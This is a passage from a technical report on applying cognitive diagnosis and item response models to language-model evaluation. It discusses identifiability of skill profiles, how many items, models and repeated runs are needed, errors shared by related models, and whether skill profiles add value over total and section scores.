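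A large enough set of ordinary items can meet that requirement, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only for almost all values of the success rates. The exceptions include the case where DINA is right and having only some of an item's required skills doesn't raise the success rate. G-DINA can therefore help separate the skills only if the language models actually have some partial success for it to use.

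### Handing over the rules

The most direct repair is to write items that supply the rules, so that they don't require identification. Add two of these to the four kinds of ordinary item, one that needs only interaction and one that needs only sufficiency, and the resulting six items meet all three conditions. Both additions are necessary. A single rules-supplied item that needs both interaction and sufficiency would separate 0, 1, 1 from the rest of its group but leave 0, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; and 0, 0, 1 indistinguishable.

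If D is given just one rules-supplied interaction item and gets it right, the probability that it has the interaction skill rises from 48% to 74%. This time the change comes from D's own behaviour.

The drawback is that giving the model the rules may change the task. A language model might easily combine two rules when a note sets them side by side but fail to combine the same two rules when they are 40 paragraphs apart. The Q-matrix's "interaction" column would then mix two abilities, and the calculation would still return a profile with high confidence. Gu and Xu's conditions apply only if the Q-matrix is correct, and no identifiability theorem can establish whether the two kinds of item measure the same skill, so this has to be tested directly.

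### Assuming that identification comes first

The evaluator could instead assume that no language model has interaction or sufficiency without identification. *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (Gu and Xu, 2019) uses the same order among three skills as an example. This assumption excludes the profiles 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1; and 0, 1, 1. Each of the five groups in the table then contains only one of the five remaining profiles, which removes the ambiguity.

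If the skills are ordered, a test also needs fewer items. Under Gu and Xu's conditions for ordered skills, a skill linked to others can need only one or two items, depending on its place in the order, while an unlinked skill needs three. For the order assumed here, five ordinary items would be enough: two for identification alone and one of each of the other three kinds. The evaluator wouldn't have to write any rules-supplied items.

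But D's answers are the same as before, so they contain no new evidence. With a uniform prior over the five permitted profiles, the probability that D has the interaction skill falls from 48% to 2% only because the evaluator has ruled out D's true profile. The evaluator would tell D's operator to simplify the exceptions and make the verification field compulsory, when D only needed help finding the relevant rules.

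This is more worrying because an evaluator has to take the order on trust unless the Q-matrix contains a single-skill item for every skill. Gu and Xu prove that the data can't reveal an arbitrary order without those items. The assumption was supposed to make them unnecessary, and an evaluator who has them can test the order but probably doesn't need to assume it.

In some subjects, people plausibly master skills in a set order. Gu and Xu describe an analysis by Templin and Hoffman of 2,922 people who took the grammar section of an English examination. Templin and Hoffman found evidence that test-takers master lexical rules first, then cohesive rules (which link parts of a text), then the rules for forming words and sentences. That order leaves only four of the eight possible skill profiles. The test had several items for each skill alone, so its data could provide evidence about the order.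 The result provides little evidence about language models, which don't follow a curriculum.

### Leaving a skill unclassified

The third repair keeps the test as it is and reports less. The answers determine the probability of each group of profiles, even when they don't determine how it is divided within the group. *Non-identifiability* uses these group probabilities to give a range for each skill. The minimum is the total probability of the groups in which every profile has the skill. The maximum adds the groups in which only some profiles have it.

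D's minimum probability of having the interaction skill is 0.5%, the combined probability of the profiles 1, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1. Adding the 95.6% probability of the group without identification gives a maximum of 96.1%. The suggested rule credits a test-taker with a skill if the minimum is above 50%, denies it if the maximum is below 50%, and otherwise leaves the skill unclassified. The rule therefore classifies D as lacking identification and leaves interaction and sufficiency unclassified.

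In the simulation with 5,000 test-takers, ordinary DINA misclassified between 19% and 44% of them on the third skill, depending on the starting point. The new rule reduced the error rate to 4% but left 56% of test-takers unclassified on that skill. On the second skill, it reduced the error rate from as much as 32% to 4% and left 32% unclassified.

On a test made of ordinary items, the blanks belong to the language models that lack identification, which may be the weak or cheap ones an operator hoped to improve. If 40% of the language models lack identification, about 40% will have no diagnosis for the other two skills, however many ordinary items they answer. The evaluator can estimate this share and publish it as a measure of the test's quality.

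A partial diagnosis can still be useful. D's operator knows to work on finding rules first and to look at exceptions once that has improved. For an existing benchmark that the evaluator can't change, reporting ranges seems the best choice. For a new test like the marketplace one, writing the rules-supplied items makes more sense, with ranges as a fallback if those items turn out to measure something else. Assuming an order takes the least work but is the hardest option to justify.

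### Skills that nearly always occur together

A test can satisfy every condition and still separate the skills poorly, because the conditions don't cover which language models are tested. This could happen if almost every model has either all three skills or none, which is plausible because more capable models tend to be better at most things.

In the extreme case, every language model has either none of the three skills or all of them, so only the profiles 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 exist. As Gu explains in the work on dependence, the three skills then amount to one, and the answers contain no information about the Q-matrix. An item that requires interaction and an item that requires sufficiency would divide the language models in the same way. The evaluator couldn't use the answers to check the annotators' rows or to choose between DINA and an additive formula, which disagree only about language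 models that have some but not all of the skills an item requires.

Less extreme cases can also distort a diagnosis. Suppose 49.5% of language models have no skills, 49.5% have all three, and the remaining 1% are spread evenly over the other six profiles. With those frequencies as the prior, the probability of A's true profile (1, 0, 1) after six answers is only 8%, compared with 79% under the uniform prior, and the probability that A has no skills is 84%. A's answers to all 60 items would easily outweigh the new prior, so the evaluator can correct the diagnosis of an individual language model by using more items. To learn about the items themselves, the evaluator needs more language models with mixed profiles.

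However, a moderate correlation between skills can help. Suppose a test consists of two single-skill items for each skill. The two interaction items give three independent numbers, but we need to estimate five values: two slips, two guesses and the share of language models with the skill. If interaction is statistically independent of the other skills, the other items add no information about it, and the five values aren't identifiable. If it is correlated with sufficiency, the answers to the sufficiency items provide another, noisy measurement of interaction. Gu proves that in such a test, a skill's slips and guesses are identifiable if and only if the skill is dependent on the others. With three or more single-skill items for each skill, this dependence is no longer necessary.

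Dependence between the skills helps only a little when it is weak. In their paper on the Q-matrix, Gu and Xu simulated 100 sets of values for a four-item test with two skills and increased the number of test-takers from 100 to 100,000. The estimates generally approached the true values, but much more slowly when the skills were close to independent. Gu suggests testing whether the answers to one skill's items are statistically independent of the answers to the other's. If they appear to be, the evaluator should add a third item for each skill before trusting the estimates.

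### Profiles that no language model has

The three conditions for DINA also assume that every profile occurs. Suppose every language model that can combine rules can also find them, so the profiles 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1 are missing. DINA then predicts the same results for an item with the row 0, 1, 0 as for one with the row 1, 1, 0, because no language model in the sample has the second skill without the first. Gu and Xu treat such Q-matrices as equivalent in their work on ordered skills, since no amount of data from that population could distinguish them.

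This affects the 0 for identification, which makes a rules-supplied item useful by marking it as one that doesn't require finding the rules. Only language models that can combine rules but not find them could show whether that 0 is right. Without such models, the evaluator has to rely on the annotators' judgment.

When there are many skills, some profiles will inevitably be missing. With 28 skills, the 2,765 language models that Liu and colleagues tested could cover at most one in about 97,000 of the possible profiles. Their method relies on a different theoretical guarantee, which applies as the numbers of language models, items and skills all grow together. With three skills, an evaluator can count how many language models seem to have each profile and be cautious about any conclusion that depends on a profile none of them seem to have.

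### Ability scales that can rotate

An evaluator who dislikes the all-or-nothing treatment of skills might turn to item response theory, which places test-takers on one or more continuous ability scales. With several scales, a new ambiguity appears. Suppose an item's success rate depends on a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's abilities and a₁ and a₂ are the item's weights. The same sum can be written as

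a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂)(θ₁ + θ₂) + ½(a₁ − a₂)(θ₁ − θ₂)

The right-hand side describes the same answers with two new scales, θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ − θ₂. A language model that scores 2 and 0 on the original scales scores 2 and 2 on the new ones, so it has one strength by the first description and two by the second. If the weights can take any values, we cannot tell from any set of answers which description is correct, and a scale named "interaction" may be a blend of all three skills.

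Present-or-absent skills don't have this problem, because a blend of two skills generally isn't a 0 or a 1. For continuous scales, the usual solution is to set a weight to zero wherever the Q-matrix has a 0. Gu and Xu note that factor analysis, which uses continuous scales, often has a requirement similar to their own conditions, that each factor have an item that depends on it alone. Those items stop the scales from shifting, just as single-skill items make the skill profiles distinguishable. The degrees of mastery in a neural diagnosis model such as SkillEval's might shift in a similar way, so training the network several times and comparing the results is worthwhile.

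## Gathering enough language models, items and repeated runs

The conditions so far assume unlimited answers. A real evaluator has a limited budget to spend on more items, more language models, or repeated runs of the same items on the same model. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) used item response theory to simulate the first two options. The error in the estimated item parameters fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of language models, and the error in each model's estimated ability fell in the same way with the number of items.

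Diagnosis models behave in much the same way. Adding items makes the estimate of a language model's skill profile more precise, while testing more language models improves the estimates of slip and guess rates. Repeated runs show how random one language model's answers are, but as Takayama and Shimizu point out, they don't count as additional test-takers.

### How many items a skill needs

Suppose an evaluator knows an item's slip *s* and guess *g*, and the item requires only one skill. Each answer multiplies the odds that the language model has the skill, so the logarithms of those multipliers add up. The unit of evidence on the natural logarithm scale is the nat. If the language model does have the skill, one item supplies on average

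(1 − s) × ln[(1 − s)/g] + s × ln[s/(1 − g)]

With a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.30, each item adds an average of 0.9 × ln 3 − 0.1 × ln 7 = 0.79 nats of evidence when the language model has the skill. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to ln 99 = 4.6 nats, so a model that starts at even odds needs about six items to reach them. The table compares these items with weaker ones.

| | Slip 0.10, guess 0.30 | Slip 0.25, guess 0.45 |
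|---|---|---|
| A right answer multiplies the odds by | 3 | 1.7 |
| A wrong answer divides the odds by | 7 | 2.2 |
| Average evidence per item | 0.79 nats | 0.19 nats |
| Items needed on average for 99 to 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Items needed for a 90% chance of 99 to 1 | 10 | about 50 |

The last row matters because six items are enough only on average. A language model with the skill has a 53% chance of getting all six right, and one wrong answer would leave the odds at 35 to 1. With ten items, it can get two wrong and the odds will still exceed 99 to 1.

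The marketplace test also has ten single-skill items for each skill. These should be enough on their own, because the 20 two-skill items that involve a given skill add evidence about it only if the language model also has the other skill.

These numbers assume that the items are independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a standard correction for prompts from the same template. If each template produces *m* items and the results within a template have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the ten interaction items come from two templates of five items each, with a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the ten items provide about as much information as four and a half independent ones.

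### Why 30 skills are harder than three

Liu and colleagues ran simulations with far more skills than the marketplace has. Their method had to estimate the Q-matrix and the profiles together, starting from a partly wrong draft of the matrix that it weighted only moderately. The table shows how often it recovered single skills and whole profiles.

| Skills | Items | Test-takers | Slip and guess | Single skills correct | Whole profiles correct |
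|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 97.6% | 51% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 98.2% | 61% |
| 30 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 99.7% | 92% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.2 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 15 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 99.7% | 96% |

Increasing the number of test-takers sixfold raised the share of correct profiles by ten percentage points, while doubling the number of items raised it by 41. The extra test-takers probably helped largely by improving the Q-matrix. When the method gave strong weight to the draft Q-matrix, 500 test-takers were enough to get 58% of profiles right. Improving the items helped even more than adding items, as lowering the slip and guess probabilities from 0.3 to 0.2 gave 98% correct profiles with the original 1,000 items.

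A profile is correct only if every skill in it is correct, so a profile with more skills is more likely to contain a mistake. If mistakes were independent, an accuracy of 97.6% per skill would produce a correct 30-skill profile 48% of the time, close to the 51% in the simulation, and a correct three-skill profile 93% of the time.

When the number of items is fixed, adding skills also leaves fewer items for each one. With 1,000 items and 30 skills, about 17 items tested each skill alone. Halving the skills or doubling the items raised that number to about 33 and the accuracy per skill to 99.7%. The marketplace has only ten such items per skill, so its advantage comes from having few skills and somewhat better items.

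### How many language models the slips and guesses need

Now suppose the evaluator knows which language models have the skills an item requires, and wants to estimate its slip and guess. Both are proportions, the slip among the language models with the skills and the guess among the rest. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* independent test-takers, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true slip of 0.10 and a true guess of 0.30, two pools would give these results:

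| Language models | With the required skills | Without | Standard error of slip | Standard error of guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 150 | 42 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 11 | 8 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

With 11 language models, the error in the slip estimate is as large as the slip. In practice, the error would be larger, because the evaluator has to infer which models have the skills from the same answers.

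Even with the pool of 192, the guess is rather uncertain because most systems in the pool have the skills. Evaluators naturally want to test the strongest systems, but these provide little evidence of how often a system *without* the skill gets an item right. Adding some older or smaller language models would help, provided they can read the policy and return a decision in the right format. Otherwise, the guess will reflect a different kind of failure.

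With a pool this small, the estimated slip for an item can be zero, which is a worse problem than imprecision. If the true slip is 0.10, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight language models slips on a given item. A diagnosis model using the resulting estimate of zero would treat one wrong answer as proof that a language model lacks a required skill. Oka and Okada (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts*, found many slip estimates of 0.0001 in simulations with 20 test-takers. With that slip and a guess of 0.30, a wrong answer would be 7,000 times as likely from a language model that lacks a required skill as from one that has them all.

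Oka and Okada simulated classes of 20, 40 and 160 students, using four or five skills. The true slip and guess probabilities were between 0 and 0.15 on good items and between 0.25 and 0.40 on poor items. The table shows the typical errors when they fitted DINA to 20 items by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed answers most probable.

| Test-takers | Slip, good items | Guess, good items | Slip, poor items | Guess, poor items |
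|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 160 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Even the errors with 160 test-takers are large compared with slips that are mostly below 0.15. Yet DINA often found the right profile when the items were good. Averaged over the three class sizes, it recovered 86% of whole profiles from 20 good items and 95% from 40, but only 23% from 20 poor items and 33% from 40. The evaluator can be quite wrong about the exact rates and still reach the right profile when people with the skills rarely fail and people without them rarely succeed.

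Sen and Cohen (2021), in *Sample Size Requirements for Applying Diagnostic Classification Models*, found much the same with between 50 and 5,000 test-takers. Their three-skill Q-matrix has the same six item types as the marketplace, with two, four or six items of each. Estimates of the items' values were poor below 200 test-takers, and Sen and Cohen advise using at least 500. But with four or six items of each type, the share of correct profiles hardly changed with the number of test-takers and stayed below 90% even with 5,000, so adding test-takers doesn't make up for having too few items.

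An evaluator who only wants profiles can therefore use fewer language models than one who wants to publish each item's slip and guess parameters. However, both simulations generated their answers from the same diagnosis model they then fitted, and real answers won't fit that model as closely.

### Items that look better than they are

Few evaluations of language models have close to 500 test-takers. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) had 29 to 82 for each of six safety benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) had 192 and tested whether that was enough for stable results.

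Researchers split the language models at random into two halves and fitted the same item response model to each. They picked the 25 items that discriminated best between strong and weak models in the first half, then checked those items' discrimination in the second. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination. On HarmBench, a similar benchmark, they kept 38%.

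The cause is partly selection. An item that happens to divide one set of language models perfectly gets an enormous discrimination estimate, because a steeper curve always fits such a split better. Choosing the top 25 items favours these chance splits, which don't recur with another set of language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then added priors, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values unless the data are strong. With the priors, the items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

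These figures come from item response theory, but a diagnosis has the same weakness. If the marketplace evaluator tried out 200 items and kept the 60 with the lowest estimated slips and guesses, some would be kept only because their estimates came out low by chance. The evaluator should choose items with one group of language models and estimate the chosen items' final slips and guesses with another. Splitting the models at random may still make the items look better than they are, because two versions of the same system can end up in different groups.

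### What repeated runs can add

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 programming problems to 16 models and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

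They write the variance of a score as

(σ² + w/R)/N

Here N is the number of problems and R is the number of runs of each. σ² measures how much the chance of success varies from problem to problem, and *w* measures the randomness between runs of the same problem. Adding runs shrinks only *w*/R, while adding problems shrinks the whole expression. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median language model and by 23% for the most random one. The models ran at a fairly low randomness setting, so repeated runs could help more at higher settings.

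Counting every run as a separate answer is a serious mistake. When Zhou and colleagues did this for comparison, their intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. The error can be much larger in a diagnosis. Suppose A removes the verified seller's chef's knife in all five runs. If A has the identification skill, one wrong answer counts 7 to 1 against interaction, and treating all five as independent would raise that to 7⁵, or 16,807 to 1. But the evidence should stay close to 7 to 1, because A has made the same mistake about the same listing five times.

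The evaluator can instead reduce the runs to one answer per item, such as the majority decision. In the best case, where all slips and guesses are random from run to run, the majority of three runs would lower a slip of 0.10 to 0.03 and a guess of 0.30 to 0.22. Each item would then supply 1.37 nats instead of 0.79, so four items would be enough where single runs need six. This requires 12 answers instead of six, but an item that one person writes and two people annotate costs far more than a few extra runs. If most mistakes persist from run to run, as they did for Zhou and colleagues, the gain will be much smaller.

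A better reason to repeat runs is to find out whether a language model's mistakes are random. If B fails a different interaction item on each run, its slips are probably random. If it fails the same one every time and gets the other interaction items right, the evaluator should reread that item, its answer key and its row in the Q-matrix. Two or three runs are enough for this, and Zhou and colleagues found that they were also enough to estimate the randomness.

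The runs also need to be independent. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that one language model tended to get right or wrong together. Independent answers showed no such groups. The groups appeared when all questions in a pass shared a random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. An evaluator who learns the Q-matrix from the answers could mistake such a group for a skill, so each item should get its own seed.

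### Relatives in the pool

The standard errors above assume independent test-takers, but many language models are closely related. A developer may release one system in several sizes, which other people then retrain or compress. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compared the probabilities that systems gave to possible continuations. Copies of one system stored at different numerical precision were on average 0.20 apart, while different systems were 0.51 apart. Three compressed copies of one system add very little independent information to the pool.

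Different models from the same developer share some mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Having the same developer raised this rate by about seven percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by about eight. On a separate leaderboard, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

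Systems can still share errors after related models are removed from the sample. When two systems were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate, even if they had different developers and architectures. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99% of the time. This evidence is somewhat indirect for a diagnosis because it concerns which wrong answer two systems choose, while DINA assumes only that their chances of being wrong are independent once their skill profiles are known. Two otherwise unrelated systems could choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible.

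The correction for templates gives a rough estimate of how much precision is lost when language models come from the same family. Suppose the 192 models came from 24 families of eight, and that members of a family with the same profile had a correlation of 0.2 in their results on an item. The divisor would be 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the 192 models would be equivalent to 80 independent models. The standard error of the guess would rise from 0.07 to 0.11.

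In a small pool, one unusual model or family can also create a pattern that looks like a skill. Among the 24 language models that Ali compared, the strongest pattern apart from overall ability was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Most of what remained came from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. The marketplace evaluator should vary the order in which the prompt lists "allow", "remove" and "ask for information", so that a preference for a position isn't mistaken for a missing skill.

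The simplest protection is to estimate the slips and guesses from one or two members of each family, then hold those values fixed when computing profiles for the rest. Another is to leave out one family at a time, estimate everything again and check whether the other language models' profiles change. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, uses a similar check on the choice of items. It selected questions that fooled a panel of systems from five developers, which could put those developers' other systems at a disadvantage. It therefore rescored each family on the questions that would have qualified without that family's panel member. The same bias could arise in the marketplace if the evaluator kept mainly the listings that one system got wrong.

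### Making do with a small pool

If only 11 language models are available, giving all items of a type the same slip and the same guess most reduces the number of values to estimate. The 60 marketplace items then need 12 values instead of 120. For a type whose skills eight of the language models have, the slip is estimated from 80 answers instead of eight, and its standard error falls from 0.11 to about 0.03. The standard error of the guess falls from 0.26 to about 0.08.

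This works only if the items within a type are about equally hard. An item with a wrong answer key also can no longer get a high slip of its own, which would have removed its influence, so the evaluator has to find such items beforehand.

Priors offer a compromise in which each item keeps its own slip rate, but the evaluator adds imaginary answers typical of the item's type. Suppose there are 20 of these answers, including two failures. If three of eight language models with the skills fail an item, the prior lowers the estimated slip rate from 3/8, or 0.38, to 5/28, or 0.18. If none of them fails, the estimate is 2/28, or 0.07, rather than zero, so no single answer can settle the diagnosis. With 150 language models and 56 failures, the prior would hardly matter, since the estimate would be 0.34 with it and 0.37 without it.

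The centre of the prior affects the slip estimates. Oka and Okada used a prior that treated every slip from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its average was 0.5. With 20 test-takers and 20 good items, the estimated slips were 0.24 too high on average. The profiles were still nearly as accurate as those from maximum likelihood. An evaluator with 11 language models can't estimate how common the eight profiles are, and would do better to keep a uniform prior over the profiles or use one from an earlier, larger evaluation.

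The probabilities a language model gives to each possible answer carry more information than whether its answer was right or wrong. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 test-takers with probabilities to 100 without them improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 without. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a larger benefit for the simplest item response model, where two simulated test-takers with probabilities did as well as 64 or more with right-or-wrong answers. Both simulations assume that the probabilities follow the statistical model closely. Many commercial systems don't reveal these probabilities, and a system that reasons before it decides has no single probability to read off.

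The evaluator can also classify a test-taker without estimating slip and guess rates. In *A Nonparametric Approach to Cognitive Diagnosis by Proximity to Ideal Response Patterns*, Chiu and Douglas (2013) proposed comparing a test-taker's answers with the ideal responses for each profile and choosing the profile with the fewest mismatches. This method needs only the answers and the Q-matrix, so it works with a single test-taker. On the 60 marketplace items, A's answers differ from the ideal responses for its true profile (1, 0, 1) on 12 items. The next closest profile is (1, 1, 1), with 24 mismatches.

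Counting mismatches gives the same ranking as DINA would if every slip and guess had one common value below 0.5, so it goes wrong when lucky guesses are much more likely than slips. Suppose a language model gets seven of ten single-skill items right. Counting credits it with the skill, because having the skill would mean three mismatches and lacking it would mean seven. With a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.50, DINA would put the odds at about 2 to 1 against the skill. Counting also gives no probability, so readers can't tell a narrow win from a clear one unless the evaluator reports the runner-up.

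In Oka and Okada's simulations, counting recovered 84% of whole profiles from 20 good items, about as many as DINA. With poor items, it recovered 30%, compared with 23% for DINA. But counting was more sensitive to errors in the Q-matrix. With 40 good items and a fifth of the Q-matrix's entries wrong, it recovered 63% of profiles, while DINA fitted by maximum likelihood recovered 78%. Counting also did badly when having only some of an item's required skills raised the chance of success. With 20 good items of that kind, it recovered 57% of profiles, compared with 80% for the diagnosis model that had generated the answers.

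*Cognitive Diagnosis for Small Educational Programs* presents the general version of the method, which removes that last restriction and works with any of the usual diagnosis models. Cui, Liu and Xu (2023), in *Consistency Theory of General Nonparametric Classification Methods in Cognitive Diagnosis*, later proved that its classifications are consistent under weaker conditions than earlier proofs required. Consistency concerns large amounts of data, so the proof gives limited assurance to an evaluator with ten items per skill.

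An evaluator with 11 language models can sensibly fit DINA with slip and guess parameters shared among items of the same type, and count mismatches as a check. If the two methods disagree about a skill, writing more single-skill items for it and giving them to the affected language models will usually resolve the disagreement sooner than finding a twelfth model.

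## Comparing a skill profile with a total score

Building a skill profile for a language model takes a Q-matrix, single-skill items and a pool of other language models, while a total score takes only an answer key and a count of correct answers. The profile is worth the extra work only if it helps someone predict or decide something that simpler scores don't help with.

The total score has strong advantages over a skill profile. It pools every answer, so chance affects it less than it affects any other score from the same test. The 95% confidence interval for language model A's 36 out of 60 is roughly 47% to 71%, while the interval for its 3 out of 10 on single-skill interaction items is 11% to 60%. An error in the Q-matrix or a badly chosen formula for combining skills does not change the total. Few readers will misunderstand "36 out of 60", but many could misread the 0.88 in "identification: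 0.88", which is a probability, as a degree of mastery.

### Predicting new answers and repairs

An evaluator can test a profile by holding back some items, computing the profile from the rest and using it to predict the held-back answers. The total score and the section scores can be used to make the same predictions, so the evaluator can compare all three. A common measure is log-loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability each prediction gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and assigning a 50% probability to every outcome gives 0.69.

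Suppose A keeps answering correctly 90% of the time on items that require only skills it has, and 30% of the time on all others. The table gives the expected log-loss for each kind of prediction.

| Prediction for A based on | New items of the six types | New items that need all three skills |
|---|---|---|
| Total score (60% for every item) | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Six section scores | 0.47 | No section to go by |
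| Skill profile | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The profile easily beats the total score but only ties with the section scores, which already separate what A can do from what it can't. Section scores are therefore a much more demanding comparison than the total. The profile has an advantage over them on a combination of skills that the original test didn't contain. It should also do better when each section has only two or three items, because it pools evidence about a skill from every item type that needs it.

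A profile can also predict the effect of a repair. If the marketplace rewrote its policy so that no rule modified another, the profiles imply that A would go from 36 right answers to about 54, while B would stay at 36. Their equal totals give no reason to expect a difference. An operator probably cares more about this kind of prediction than about predictions for unseen items, but checking it requires an experiment.

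### When a section score adds something

Testing companies have long had to decide whether to report section scores to schools that ask for them. In 2008, Shelby Haberman, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, proposed that a section score adds value if it predicts the true section score better than the total score does. The true section score is the average a test-taker would get over an endless supply of similar items.

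A score from a short section is noisy. If the sections measure nearly the same thing, the total score can be a better guide to a model's skill in one section than that section's own score, because the total includes more items.

The calculation needs three numbers. The reliability of the section score, r(section), is the share of its variance between test-takers that comes from differences in their true scores. The reliability of the total, r(total), is the same share for the whole test. The third number, ρ, is the correlation between true section scores and true total scores. The section score adds value if

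r(section) > ρ² × r(total)

The ten single-skill interaction items have a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.30. If half the language models have the skill, true scores are 9 out of 10 for models with the skill and 3 for the rest, which gives a variance of 9. Chance adds a variance of 10 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.9 for models with the skill and 10 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 2.1 for the rest, or 1.5 on average. The reliability of the section score is therefore 9 ÷ 10.5 = 0.86.

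The other side of the inequality depends on how many language models have a mixed profile, meaning one or two of the three skills. In the table's first column, all eight profiles are equally common. In the other two columns, the models without a mixed profile are split evenly between having none of the skills and having all three.

| | 75% mixed | 10% mixed | 1% mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the section score | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
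| Reliability of the total score | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ρ² | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ρ² × reliability of the total | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Does the section score add value? | Yes | No | No |

The same ten items are very informative in one pool and redundant in another. The break-even point for this test is about 12% mixed profiles. Haberman also considered predicting the true section score from a weighted combination of the section score and the total. With 10% mixed profiles, the combination accounts for 92% of the variance, compared with 87% for the total alone, so a section score that fails the criterion can still improve the prediction.

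The criterion describes the pool on average, so it can mislead an operator who has one language model to repair. Even if few language models in the pool have mixed profiles, A is one of the few whose section score matters.

A long section's score can add value to the total score even when it correlates very strongly with the rest of the test. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analyzed the answers of 1,000 language models to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. After correction for unreliability, scores on the 3,153 science and mathematics questions correlated at 0.977 with scores on the rest. If true scores vary by similar amounts in both sections, the total would predict about 97% of the variance in true science and mathematics scores. A section of 3,153 questions almost certainly has a reliability above 97%, so its score adds value, but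 a section of 50 questions wouldn't be reliable enough to do so.

The small difference affects choices at the top of the ranking. Paquin and Jain found that picking the best 50 language models by total score missed about 22% (roughly 11) of the 50 best at science and mathematics. Non-science questions make up more than three quarters of the test, so they dominate the total. Some of the missed models were presumably near-ties around the cut-off, but an operator who needs mathematics would still do better to use the mathematics score.

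### Published profiles of language models

Four studies have profiled the skills of language models on a fairly large scale. This report has already drawn on the methods of three. The fourth, *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), covers mathematical abilities ranging from algebra to multi-step problem solving.

| | Subject | Language models | Items | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arda and colleagues | Five general benchmarks | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 |
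| Liu and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 2,765 | 903 | 28 |
| Kuang and colleagues | Finance and accounting | 30 | 210 | 70 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics | 41 | Three benchmarks | 35 |

Arda and colleagues' SkillEval has been through the most thorough comparisons. A language model listed the skills each item needs, and the researchers grouped about 13,000 phrases into 100 skills. Three annotators then looked at 780 pairings of a skill with an item, and in 83.6% of cases the majority agreed that the item needed the skill. They didn't check for skills the list had missed.

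The profiles are very stable when the diagnosis model is retrained. Arda and colleagues trained it five times from different random starts, and a skill's estimates correlated at 0.96 on average between runs. The rival system IRTNet describes each language model by hundreds of unnamed abilities, and its estimates had a correlation of about zero between runs. Rotating one run's scales to match another's raised that only to between 0.10 and 0.43. But every run used the same answers, so the 0.96 doesn't measure how much a profile would change if the language models took a different test.

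SkillEval predicted less accurately than a simpler method in one comparison and than a less interpretable method in another, as measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| | Items seen in training | New items |
|---|---|---|
| One-scale item response theory | 86.2% | Cannot predict |
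| IRTNet, largest version | 81.7% | 75.4% |
| SkillEval | 81.7% | 72.2% |

The one-scale method gives each language model a single ability, yet it is the best at predicting answers to items that models have already answered. It estimates each item's difficulty from those answers, while SkillEval infers difficulty from the item's text. This difference may explain the gap more than the number of abilities does. Because it needs answers to estimate difficulty, the one-scale method cannot predict answers to an item that no model has tried.

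SkillEval estimated a language model's score on a whole benchmark better than IRTNet did. For IFEval, which tests instructions about format such as word limits, SkillEval's predicted scores for new items had a correlation of 0.966 with the actual scores, compared with 0.718 for IRTNet.

In an appendix, Arda and colleagues correlated each skill's estimated mastery with accuracy on new items for that skill, after removing what simpler scores could predict. The correlation was 0.35 after removing overall accuracy, compared with 0.22 for randomly reassigned items. It was 0.135 after removing the five benchmark scores, compared with about zero for reassigned items, and only 0.021 after removing accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 subtasks. The profiles therefore add information to the total and benchmark scores, but almost none to the subtask scores.

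A profile might still help with decisions. Arda and colleagues used theirs for routing, choosing a language model separately for each question. On 1,905 new questions, routing gave the right answer 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model. Another version of the routing rule matched the strongest model's accuracy at a quarter of its computing cost.

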